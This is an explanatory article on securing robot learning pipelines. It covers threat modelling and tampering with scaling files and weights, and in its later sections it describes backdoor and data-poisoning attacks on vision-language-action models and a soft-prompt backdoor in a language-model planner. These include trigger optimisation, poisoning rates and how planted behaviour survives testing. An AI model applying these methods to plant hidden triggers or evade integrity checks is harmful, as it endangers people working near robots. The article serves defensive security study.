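# Security of robot learning pipelines

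## How a robot learning pipeline works and how altering it changes behaviour

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which engineers train a robot's behaviour from data instead of programming it rule by rule. Training produces a *policy*, a function that turns observations into actions. An *observation* is whatever the policy receives at each step, such as camera images, joint positions, distances to nearby objects or a written instruction. An *action* is what it outputs, such as target joint positions or wheel speeds. In practice the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the settings needed to run it. A robot learning pipeline is the whole process that produces the policy and runs it on a robot, from data collection through training, testing, packaging and delivery to the loop that runs on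 the robot.

Securing the pipeline means controlling which policy moves the robot and what input that policy receives. Ordinary software security tends to do only part of this, because an attacker can change the robot's behaviour by editing numbers, and conventional checks often cover just programs.

### From demonstrations to a checkpoint

A developer who wants a robot arm to put parts into a bin can do nearly every step of the work with LeRobot, an open-source library maintained by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The paper *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the steps fit together. The data usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm by remote control while software records the images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts a neural network's weights until its output for a recorded observation is close to what the person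 did. This is called imitation learning, and it needs little data for a narrow task. For ACT, a popular small policy with 52 million weights, 50 real-world demonstrations can be enough. Developers can also use data that other people have collected. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had openly shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format.

The other main route is reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises, in a simulator or on the real arm, and a *reward function* scores its behaviour. The reward function is a formula, or itself a trained model, and training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

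J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Suppose the reward formula gives one point for each part in the bin and subtracts ten for coming within half a metre of a person. If someone deletes the second term, training will produce an arm that is probably quicker and has never learned to keep its distance. Nobody could tell from the resulting weights that the term had existed. The change can also take effect quickly. Cadene and colleagues cite a method that combines a learned reward with human corrections and reaches near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks within one to two hours of real-world training.

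A team can start from a downloaded *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the team's own demonstrations. Some teams leave the large model unchanged and train an adapter, a small separate set of parameters that changes how the large model behaves. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is a current VLA. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0*, GR00T's vision-language model feeds an "action head", the part of the network that generates the movements, and users can load NVIDIA's published weights directly.

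Anyone who builds on such a model inherits everything that went into it, possibly including a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor from its planting, through a dormant phase in which it survives training and ordinary validation, to its activation by something as plain as a sign or an object in view. The paper adds a further phase, in which the system stores the attacked episode as legitimate experience and so carries the damage into later learning.

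Training programs save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*. A downloaded checkpoint is generally a folder. In a forum post titled *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user of the VLA pi05_base listed the files in its release, which were a file of weights, a configuration file, and two files that describe how to prepare the policy's inputs and convert its outputs. Those last two files affect every movement the robot makes.

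### From the checkpoint to the motors

Neural networks work best on numbers of similar, modest size, but sensor readings come in different units and ranges. One channel may run from 0 to 180 degrees while another is in metres. The software therefore rescales each input before the policy receives it, for instance by subtracting that quantity's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. It then reverses the operation on the policy's outputs to convert them to real units.

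Hugging Face's *Introduction to Processors* describes the control loop. In each cycle, software on the robot reads the sensors, a preprocessor scales and formats the readings, the policy computes an action, a postprocessor converts that action into robot units, and the robot receives the command.

Running a large policy once per movement is slow. Cadene and colleagues measured about 209 milliseconds for one pass through π0, a VLA with 3.5 billion weights, on a high-end graphics card, against 5 milliseconds for ACT. All the imitation-trained policies in LeRobot therefore output a chunk of several future actions, which the robot carries out at its own fixed rate while the policy computes the next chunk. The library also lets the policy run on a separate server that sends actions to the robot over a network, so the file that most needs protecting may not be on the robot.

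Export and delivery come between training and this loop. Export converts the network into a form suited to the robot's hardware, and information is easily lost in the process. The pi05_base user was attempting such an export and could not find the scaling statistics in the release. Anyone in that position has to get the statistics elsewhere or compute new ones, and the robot's behaviour then depends on a file with a different origin from the weights. Delivery often happens over the air. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a security review of humanoid robots, count update channels among the features that expose these robots to attacks that older models of industrial control do not fully capture.

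### Where the policy sits beside conventional software

A conventional mobile robot divides its work among several programs. A mapping program combines sensor readings into a map and estimates the robot's position on it. A path planner searches the map for a route that avoids obstacles, and a motor controller turns the route into wheel speeds, correcting errors many times a second. Middleware, most often ROS 2, carries messages between these programs. Engineers wrote all of this code, so if the planner has to keep the robot half a metre away from obstacles, an inspector can find that number and the line that uses it.

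Whatever a learned policy has learned about keeping clear of people is spread across its weights rather than written in a single line of code. Cadene and colleagues contrast the classical chain of separate modules with policies that map observations directly to actions. Surve and colleagues model humanoids in seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, application and social interface. In that model, a vision-language-action (VLA) model would take over much of perception and decision-making, while the layers beneath could keep their old software.

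Many practical systems use one model for perception, another for dividing up the task, and a VLA or a conventional controller for movement. Liu and colleagues point out that each connection between these components is a trust boundary, since controllers are designed on the assumption that the commands they receive are feasible. A motor controller that receives a target speed of 1.2 metres per second will hold that speed accurately, but it has no input that could show a person is in the way. So a robot can drive into someone while its mapping, planning and motor control all work as designed and match the vendor's release bit for bit. The old planner will catch some of these errors if it still checks each movement against the map. If the policy's actions go straight to the motor controller, nothing will catch them unless the builders added a separate safeguard.

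### One edited number

Consider a delivery robot whose policy receives, among other things, the distance to the nearest person. The preprocessor computes

scaled value = (x − mean) / spread

with a mean of 2.0 m and a spread of 1.0 m. A person at 0.8 m gives −1.2, and in training the policy learned to brake at values like that. Now someone edits the stored mean to 1.0 m. The same person at the same 0.8 m gives −0.2. In training −0.2 meant 1.8 m, so the policy computes the action that suits a person 1.8 m away.

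| True distance | Scaled value, mean 2.0 m | Scaled value, mean 1.0 m | Distance the policy responds to after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 m |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 m |
| 3.0 m | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 m |

To the policy, everyone now appears a metre further away than they are. If it had learned to brake at about 1.2 m, it will now brake at about 0.2 m. The weights and code are unchanged. The mapping program reads the same sensor through its own settings, so it still places the person at 0.8 m.

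How much harm this would do on a real robot depends on the policy's other inputs. A policy that also receives camera images might partly compensate for the fault. If the robot misjudged every distance by a metre, it might soon scrape a shelf and alert its operators. If it misjudged only its distance to people and worked in an open hall, the fault could go unnoticed until somebody stepped in front of it.

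The files are about as simple as the example suggests. According to *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for π0, the developers compute these numbers over the training data and store them alongside the checkpoint. Dexmal's *calvin-db-oft / norm_stats.json*, a scaling file on Hugging Face, contains seven minimum and seven maximum values in 416 bytes of readable text. LeRobot saves the scaling steps as a configuration file and small state files, as Hugging Face's *Processors* explains. LeRobot also lets users substitute other statistics when they load the policy. Hugging Face's *Implement your own Robot Processor* sensibly recommends this to people who adapt a pretrained policy to their own robot, but it means the numbers in use can differ from those in the file even if nobody has changed the file.

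*Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes an experiment, not involving machine learning, in which Quarta and colleagues altered an industrial robot's calibration parameters, which its controller uses to compensate for known measurement errors. The servo motor then moved erratically because the controller was correcting for the wrong error. An operator may well notice erratic movement, but a policy with a shifted distance input could be harder to spot because the robot could still move smoothly while getting too close to people.

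### Altered weights and altered inputs

Weights are harder to edit for a specific purpose than a mean, since hardly any single weight has an evident meaning. But an attacker needs to change very few of them to disrupt a policy. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for the individual bits that, when flipped, would push a VLA's actions furthest off course. In one suite of simulated manipulation tasks, flipping three chosen bits in a model of about seven billion weights cut the success rate from 88% to zero in 50 attempts. Three hundred random flips left it at 80%, so the damage depends far more on which bits are flipped than on how many. Policies that build up an action by repeated refinement needed roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips. When 100 such flips were emulated on a real arm running one of these policies, it succeeded in none of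 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 for the unaltered policy and 16 of 20 with random flips.

Gao and colleagues changed the stored weights directly. They did not show that an attacker could cause those particular bit flips in a working robot's memory, and they assumed an attacker who already knows the weights and may share memory with the policy. Their headline figures also count failed tasks, such as not picking up a cup, which do not necessarily hurt anyone. Still, if flipping three bits can disable a policy, its weights need protection against even tiny changes.

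An attacker can also change a robot's behaviour by altering the policy's inputs rather than the policy itself. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that small changes to the written command changed the behaviour of a real robot, even after extra training for that deployment. Attacks still succeeded in 83.7% of trials when the spacing in the commands was tidied beforehand. Such an attack does not require changing any file on the robot, so a file integrity check would not detect it.

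### Hashes, keys and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function reads the whole file and outputs a fixed number of bits (256 for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one weight, or one digit of a stored mean, changes the fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same fingerprint. To check a file, a robot computes its hash and compares it with the expected value. The check depends on a trustworthy source for the expected value, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash will pass it.

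A *digital signature* deals with that. The developer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. A signing program combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file and the key pair, but cannot use that key to make new signatures. The robot therefore needs a trustworthy copy of the public key and checking software that nobody has tampered with. Secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next, is partly meant to protect both.

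People often run together three questions that these tools do not answer equally well.

A matching hash shows that a file was unaltered at the time of the check, but only for the files that were hashed. On the delivery robot, a hash of the scaling file would have exposed the edit, but a hash of the weights and programs would have missed it, so developers do better to sign weights, scaling and configuration as one unit. That still would not catch someone who substitutes other statistics at load time, unless the check also covers the loading settings. It would also miss the bit flips that Gao and colleagues consider, which would occur in memory after the file had passed the check.

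A valid signature on a model file shows that exactly that file was signed with the private key. It doesn't show who approved the file or how carefully they checked it. A thief who has the key can produce equally valid signatures, and so can a build server that automatically signs the output of each training run.

Hashes and signatures can't show whether a policy behaves well. If an attacker plants a backdoor in a set of demonstrations, and the developer trains on them in good faith and signs the checkpoint, the file is unaltered and the approval is genuine, but the robot will still misbehave when the trigger appears. The same applies to a robot arm trained with a reward function that has lost its penalty for approaching people. Evidence of good behaviour has to come from testing the policy and monitoring it in operation, although a backdoor in the dormant phase that Liu and colleagues describe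 can also pass ordinary tests.

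## Listing what must be protected and from whom

A threat model is a written record of what an attacker could change, who could change it, and what would happen if they did. Security teams write one before they choose protections, because signing, testing and monitoring all take effort and none of them protects against everything. For a robot learning pipeline, the threat model starts with a list of artefacts, meaning the files, keys and message streams that affect what the robot does.

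Suppose a logistics company runs 200 warehouse robots. Each robot drives with conventional navigation software, and a learned policy controls the arm that picks goods off shelves. The policy has 3 billion weights, which take up 6 GB at two bytes each. The company started from a downloaded VLA, fine-tuned it on demonstrations from its own staff and an outside contractor, refined it by reinforcement learning in simulation, and now sends new versions to the robots over the air. Each robot makes 500 picks a day, so the fleet makes 100,000.

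All 200 arms run the same policy, so a bad release affects all of them. The fleet also encounters rare faults more often than a single test robot would. If a backdoor's trigger appeared by chance in one pick out of 100,000, a test robot would encounter it about once in 200 days, and the fleet about once a day.

### Artefacts and who can write to them

The company's list might look like the table below. A provenance record is a signed statement of which data, reward definition, code and base model produced a checkpoint. A policy bundle is all the files that determine a policy's behaviour, signed as one unit. A safety filter is a separate controller that changes or blocks any action that would violate a stated limit.

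| Artefact | Who can change it | Physical consequence | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Staff, the contractor, publishers of shared datasets | Arm learns a wrong movement, perhaps only after a trigger | Provenance records, screening of new data |
| Base model and adapters | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's account | All arms inherit planted behaviour | Fixed versions, tests for hidden behaviour |
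| Reward function | Machine-learning engineers | Arm works faster and keeps less distance from people | Second person's approval of every change |
| Training code and libraries | Engineers, outside maintainers, automated build accounts | Any of the above | Code review, fixed versions |
| Weights, scaling file, configuration and action limits | Training jobs, storage administrators, holders of storage keys | Arm misjudges distances or moves too fast | One signature over the whole policy bundle |
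| Signing key | Administrators of the key store or build server | Robots accept an attacker's policy as genuine | Key in dedicated hardware, two approvers |
| Update server | Its operators, or a thief with their accounts | All arms receive a wrong or outdated policy | Signature and version checks on each robot |
| Policy on the robot | Maintenance staff, thieves, malicious software | One arm misbehaves | Secure boot, checks at loading |
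| Observations and commands | Devices and programs on the robot's network | Arm reaches for the wrong place or towards a person | Authenticated messages, safety filter |
| Recordings kept for retraining | Robots, storage administrators | A later policy learns from false episodes | Provenance records |

The second column takes the most work. A list of job titles is not enough, because programs write most of these files, using accounts and keys that people can steal or borrow. Microsoft's *Threat Model* for its Physical AI Toolchain, a set of templates for training and running robot policies in Microsoft's cloud, describes two examples. One script gives every new user at least nine administrator-level roles. The training scripts also fall back on a storage access key when the normal login fails, so anyone who obtains that key may be able to alter the training data.

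The company then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that different people control or that have different privileges. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between a private network and the public internet as an example, and advises that data crossing a boundary may need to be validated or blocked. In the warehouse, data crosses a boundary when the contractor's recordings enter the training set, when a checkpoint goes to be signed, and when a policy bundle is sent to a robot.

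If nothing checks what crosses a boundary, whoever controls one side has much control over the other. For example, if a build server signs policies automatically, anyone who can alter the demonstrations, the reward function or the code can in effect get a policy signed.

Recordings from working robots also become training data, so some items on the list feed into others. Liu and colleagues say that the origin of logs, maps and execution feedback, among other things, must stay traceable. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* recommends that teams rethink their trust boundaries and assume compromise from the start. For the warehouse, that would mean checking even the recordings from the company's own robots.

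### What STRIDE finds and misses

A list of standard threat types helps a team notice attack routes it has overlooked. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Its name comes from the initials of its six categories, and Microsoft's threat model for the toolchain sorts 19 threats into them.

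| Category | Warehouse example | Threats in Microsoft's list |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A device poses as the update server | 2 |
| Tampering | Someone edits the scaling file | 3 |
| Repudiation (being able to deny an action) | An engineer changes the reward function and no log shows who did it | 1 |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies the weights and uses them to plan an attack | 5 |
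| Denial of service | A flood of messages stops the arms | 4 |
| Elevation of privilege | An account meant for labelling data can start training jobs | 4 |

Microsoft rates one threat critical and six high, and lists all seven as open. The critical one concerns Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from written templates. Terraform records the installation in a file on an operator's workstation. The file contains storage keys and passwords in plain text, along with a shared secret for the private network connection. The storage holds datasets and checkpoints, so someone who copied the file might have much of what they need to replace a policy.

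Some of the threats are worse in combination. NVIDIA's OSMO, the program that coordinates training jobs, accepts requests without a login. Microsoft's listed safeguards are that only programs inside the cluster (the group of machines that does the training) can reach OSMO, and that different kinds of work run in separate sections of the cluster. But according to another entry, nothing restricts traffic between programs in the cluster, so an attacker who took over any one of them could probably send commands to OSMO.

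The document counts 9 of the 19 threats as mitigated, but only two of those appear to have been fixed. Both concern login credentials in debugging logs, and a single code change resolved them. Microsoft appears to have accepted the remaining seven risks because other controls limit them.

None of the 19 concerns poisoned demonstrations, an altered reward function or the policy on a robot. This is partly because the document covers cloud infrastructure, but STRIDE also makes such threats easy to miss. Suppose the contractor deliberately records bad demonstrations. They log in under their own name and have permission to upload, and nobody alters the files afterwards. This is tampering only in a loose sense, and it is not spoofing or elevation of privilege. The artefact table covers this case because it lists everyone who can change the data, including those with permission.

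### Scoring a whole robot

The review of humanoid security by Surve and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University covers much of what Microsoft's list leaves out. They narrowed 530 papers to 89 and identified 39 attacks and 35 defences in them. Eleven of the attacks target decision-making, more than any other layer of the robot. These eleven include poisoned models, compromised pretrained models and malicious updates.

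They then turned the two lists into a score for a given robot. Each attack i gets a severity ωᵢ, its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each defence j, the authors judge how well it could stop attack i (γᵢⱼ) and how fully the robot implements it (μⱼ). The combined coverage against attack i is

κᵢ = 1 − (1 − γᵢ₁μ₁)(1 − γᵢ₂μ₂) … (1 − γᵢ₃₅μ₃₅)

and the score is the average coverage, weighted by severity, over the attacks that apply to that robot:

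score = 100 × Σ ωᵢκᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

If a defence rates 0.75 against an attack but the robot only half implements it, its coverage is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A second defence that rates 0.5 and is fully implemented has a coverage of 0.5. Together they cover 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.5), or about 69%.

Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%. Surve and colleagues worked from public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, so the scores partly measure what manufacturers publish. The scores aren't probabilities that an attack will fail. Surve and colleagues warn against using them to rank dissimilar robots, because a less capable robot can score higher simply by lacking a vulnerable component.

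Another weakness of the formula is that it treats defences as independent. Ten defences that each stop an eighth of attacks would together count as 74% coverage, but in practice an attacker who takes over the robot's main computer may switch off several at once. The scores have reported margins of about three to four points, based on running the calculation 1,000 times with inputs varied at random by up to 25%. But random errors in so many inputs largely cancel out, while a shared mistake, such as assuming independence, would not. For the warehouse company, the list of attacks and the gaps in coverage are probably much more useful than the single percentage.

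### How much of this has happened

The score also requires a likelihood for every attack, and there is little evidence for estimating it. Surve and colleagues drew on vulnerability records, threat reports and expert judgement. They found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the first analysis of the database, which covers data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

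That 79% covers more than robots. Of the 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. The analysis found confirmed fixes for 127 of the 255 (50%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have unconfirmed fixes. The database contains only flaws that researchers looked for and disclosed, so it can't show what share of robots in use are vulnerable.

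The security firm VicOne helped build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the community, according to its profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests. VicOne calls the community's programme "vendor-neutral". In a joint announcement with California Robotics, VicOne also promotes its own products for assessing robots before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. This interest is a reason for more caution about the group's judgement that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The group itself says the judgement is its own analysis and not a tally of proven attacks.

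Most of the publicised cases are demonstrations. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) records that a researcher in Germany remotely took control of lawnmowers and nearly ran over a journalist in the United States. VicOne says it has tracked more than 20 public incidents and vulnerability disclosures in 18 months, but it counts the two together, so the number of actual attacks is unclear.

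Many demonstrations also stop before the robot moves. *CPExploiter* (Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues) found that 76.3% of the published cyber-attacks on drones it examined only established that the software flaw existed, without testing whether it could cause a meaningful physical effect. None of this is a documented criminal attack on a learned policy. That is only mildly reassuring, because an owner might mistake a poisoned policy for an ordinary fault in the robot arm.

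### Ranking attackers by access

Because so little is known about how often attacks happen, the company is better off ranking attackers by what they can change and how many of the 200 arms those changes would affect.

If the robots install whatever the update server sends, whoever controls that server belongs at the top of the list of attackers. This attacker could replace the policy on every arm in one release without knowing how the company trained it. If the robots check signatures and the signing key is stored elsewhere, the attacker can do little more than withhold updates or send old versions with valid signatures.

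If the company signs its trained policies, the most dangerous attacker is an insider who works on training. They can change the data, the reward function or the code, and the company will sign the resulting policy. They also know which tests the policy has to pass.

The publisher of the base model can also affect all 200 arms, along with every other customer's robots. But any behaviour it plants has to survive the company's fine-tuning, and the publisher may know nothing about this warehouse or its arms. The contractor who contributes data has even less access, because they can write only their own recordings, which training mixes with everyone else's. They may never see the finished policy, but if their poisoning works, it affects the whole fleet.

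While connected to the local network, an attacker can interfere with the robots in that building. A flaw in a robot's own software may give the attacker more access. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a flaw in Universal Robots' controllers, since patched, that let anyone who could reach a particular network port run commands without logging in.

Someone with physical access to one robot may gain complete control of it, but that robot does only 0.5% of the fleet's picks. Surve and colleagues point out that humanoids work in hospitals and public venues where strangers can walk up to them, so physical access is easier there than in a closed warehouse.

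Putting physical access last is safe only if one robot's credentials are useless on the others. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum cleaner could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region, though the manufacturer has since fixed this. Fortune (2026) covered another case, in which one person gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums. If the warehouse robots all share a key, a thief who steals one could reach as many robots as the update server can.

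## Protecting demonstrations and base models from planted behaviour

A backdoor can enter the warehouse company's policy through the contractor's demonstrations or through the downloaded base model.

### How a policy learns the exception

Suppose the company fine-tunes its policy on 5,000 demonstrations, and the contractor has made 50 of them (1%) misleading. In each of the 50, there is a blue cup on the shelf. The written instruction asks for some ordinary item, but the arm moves the cup instead.

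Training adjusts the weights in many thousands of small steps, each meant to bring the policy's outputs closer to the recorded actions. A policy that follows the instruction makes only a small error on 4,950 of the demonstrations but a large one on the other 50. The large error shrinks only when the weights start to respond to the cup, which distinguishes those 50 from the rest, so the policy ends up following instructions unless it sees the cup.

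As a formula, training minimises

L(θ) = E_clean[ℓ(π_θ(x), a)] + λ · E_poisoned[ℓ(π_θ(x′), a*)]

Here θ stands for the weights, E for an average over examples, and ℓ for the error between the policy's action and the recorded one. An ordinary observation x is paired with the correct action a, and an observation x′ that contains the trigger is paired with the attacker's action a*. λ sets how much the poisoned examples count, and only an attacker who runs the training can choose it directly. But ordinary training averages the error over all demonstrations, so when the contractor poisons a share ρ of them, the effect is the same as setting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.01 for 1%.

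The clean success rate barely changes because the two terms apply to different inputs, and a network with billions of weights can fit both. An ordinary test contains no triggers, so it measures only how well the policy learned the first term.

Learning both normal and planted behaviour is still harder than learning one. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clean and poisoned examples pushed the weights of a shared adapter in conflicting directions 68% of the time. When clean examples outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, they outweigh them in most of these conflicts, and the policy may learn the planted behaviour only in part. This gives some protection against crude attacks, but much less against careful ones.

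### What the published attacks achieve

Attack success rates for VLAs are easy to misread because researchers count different things. Some count every trial in which the robot fails its task while the trigger is present. Others count only trials in which the robot completes a task that the attacker chose, which is much harder to achieve.

BadVLA is one of the attacks that only make the robot fail. It trains the policy in two phases that distort how the network represents a scene containing the trigger, and it leaves the recorded actions unchanged. The attacker therefore needs control of the training, and a reviewer who checked the demonstrations for wrong movements would find none. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, reran it on three VLAs in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. With an object as the trigger and 4% of the data poisoned, the robots failed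 about 98% of their tasks. When Huang and colleagues reran BadVLA with 1% of the data poisoned, the failure rate was about 77%.

GoBA also uses physical objects as triggers, but aims to make the robot finish a different task, such as moving a cup instead of the bowl it was asked for. In reruns by Huang and colleagues at a 1% poisoning rate, robots completed the attacker's task in only 13% of trials but failed the instructed task in 80%. The arm nearly always went for the trigger object. On one model, about half of all trials then failed between lifting the object and releasing it. A low attack success rate may therefore not mean that people near the arm are safe. GoBA does better with more poisoned data, and these figures come from Huang and colleagues, who developed a competing attack.

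Li and colleagues built BackdoorVLA, an attack that requires two triggers at once, an object in view and a phrase in the instruction. With 4% of the training data poisoned, simulated robots completed the attacker's task in 58% of trials on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the group of tasks. On a real arm, the rate was 50%.

Huang and colleagues' own attack is much more effective with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. They first adjusted the surface pattern, size and position of a virtual trigger object until it drew the attention of an unmodified copy of the policy. They then trained one adapter on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, so that the clean majority could not overwrite what was learned from the poisoned ones, and merged both into the policy's weights. On one group of tasks, target success was 20% with separate adapters and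 an unoptimised object, 69% with a shared adapter and the optimised object, and 86% with separate adapters and the optimised object. They also tested the attack on a real arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed one in 72. Without the trigger, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80, compared with 50 for a policy trained on clean data.

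*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack that makes the robot fail in ways that look like everyday mistakes. The trigger is an unremarkable opening phrase in the instruction. Four such phrases each produce a different fault: the gripper closes too early, grasps beside the object, opens too early, or releases the object in the wrong place. An operator who saw the arm drop a cup a few centimetres short would probably blame the calibration. The poisoned demonstrations are replays of genuine ones with a short stretch altered, 23 actions in one example. Ordinary training often fails to link the phrase to such a small change, so the attack adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for changing its actions by the right amount at the right moment. On a real arm, each fault appeared in 93% to 100% of 30 trials.

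*State Backdoor* (2026), which *TrapVLA* cites among earlier attacks, works in "state space", according to its title. In robotics, that usually means readings such as joint positions. A trigger in those readings would not need an odd object or phrase, so screening images and instructions would not reveal it.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Share poisoned | Trigger | Attack success | Clean success (unpoisoned policy) | Measured by |
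|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Data and training | 4% | Object | 98%, any failure | 87% (96%), after further clean training | Li and colleagues, simulation; clean rate from a separate rerun |
| GoBA | Data | 1% | Object | 13%, chosen task | 82% (91%) | Huang and colleagues, simulation |
| BackdoorVLA | Data | 4% and 1% | Object and phrase | 58% at 4%, 15.5% at 1%, chosen task | 82% (91%) at 1% | Li and colleagues at 4%, Huang and colleagues at 1%, simulation |
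| *Sparse Poison* attack | Data and training | 1% | Optimised object | 78%, chosen task | 87% (91%) | Huang and colleagues, simulation |
| The same | Data and training | 1% | Blue cup | 57.5%, chosen task | 60% (62.5%) | Huang and colleagues, real arm |
| TrapVLA | Data and training | Not stated | Opening phrase | 96%, chosen fault | 95% (97%) | Liu and colleagues, simulation |
| The same | Data and training | Not stated | Opening phrase | 93–100%, chosen fault | 93% and 100% (97% and 100%) | Liu and colleagues, real arm, two tasks |

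The most successful attacks in this table need control of the training as well as the data. A contractor who can only submit recordings is closer to the GoBA row, where the attack lowers the clean success rate by about nine points on average, which the company might notice. In one group of long tasks, the clean success rate fell from 94.5% to 58.2%. Huang and colleagues took the unpoisoned rates from other published evaluations, so some of these gaps may come from differences in testing.

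The contractor could still pose a threat. The company started from a downloaded VLA, so the contractor may be able to download the same model and optimise a trigger object against it without access to the company's systems.

### MuTRAP and the knife demonstration

Some robots plan with a large language model, which turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for other software to carry out. The model often runs on a central server that many robots share. Developers tune a *soft prompt* for each kind of robot instead of retraining the model. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned numbers that the software places in front of the user's words. It is an adapter that steers the model towards plans that suit that kind of robot.

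Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, hid a backdoor in the soft prompt and left the language model unchanged. Their attacker either supplies the tuning dataset or runs the tuning, and has a copy of the model at that stage. Once the robot is in use, the attacker cannot change the model, soft prompt or robot, and has to get a trigger word into a request to activate the backdoor.

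The attack first uses an optimisation program to search the model's vocabulary for made-up words that most readily push it towards the harmful plan. The attacker then adds a trigger word to the request in a tenth of the ordinary examples and replaces the correct plan in each with a harmful one. Tuning fits the soft prompt to the clean and altered examples together, using the same kind of two-part objective as the VLA attacks.

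Optimising the trigger words matters most when the attacker wants many triggers. With ten triggers chosen by hand, the least effective succeeded 86.7% of the time, and unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Ordinary use would probably expose such a backdoor. With ten optimised triggers, the least effective succeeded 97.5% of the time, and unrelated words set off the plan in 2.5% of cases. Different triggers can also produce different plans.

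Al Nahian and colleagues reported attack success between 97.3% and 100% on seven language models, but they scored the text of the plans and gave partial credit. If the harmful plan is to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand, a plan with only the first two steps scores two-thirds. Their clean accuracy, 99.4% to 100%, measures how rarely harmful steps appear in plans for ordinary requests, not whether those plans work.

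They tested that separately by running plans for six household tasks in a simulator. Average success rose by two to seven points after the attack on all five models, but results on individual tasks changed a lot. With one model, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Some of this may be variation between training runs. A buyer would have trouble using such changes as a warning sign anyway, since they would have no unpoisoned version to compare with.

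The real-robot demonstration used an industrial arm on a wheeled base. When asked to serve an apple, with the trigger word added, the robot was meant to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The demonstration drew press attention when the work appeared at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, wrote that a robot attacked a "human" hand (his quotation marks) with a knife after a single trigger word. His account is broadly right and mentions that the knife was a toy, but the title wrongly calls the robot a humanoid.

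Koetsier also reported a near-100% success rate "across various robot models", but the paper's figure is for language models writing plans. Al Nahian and colleagues used one robot and gave no number of trials, so their demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably. Koetsier accurately quoted their statement that the demonstration "shows that this security threat can be fatal", but a toy knife and a toy hand are weak support for that claim.

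Koetsier also says the flaw is almost impossible to detect because the main programming looks normal during security checks. Al Nahian and colleagues ran no such checks and discussed defences only as future work. Their design does leave the large model's weights unchanged, so its hash would match the publisher's. The backdoor is in the soft prompt, a separate set of a few hundred thousand numbers, and a company that checks only the large model will miss it. The company can also hash and sign the soft prompt, record who tuned it and on what data, and test it together with the model.

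### Why fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor

When a company fine-tunes a downloaded base model on its own clean demonstrations, the training largely overwrites behaviour planted by older attacks. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a vision-language-action model (VLA) and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The success rate of BadVLA, one of the older attacks, fell to 31.7%.

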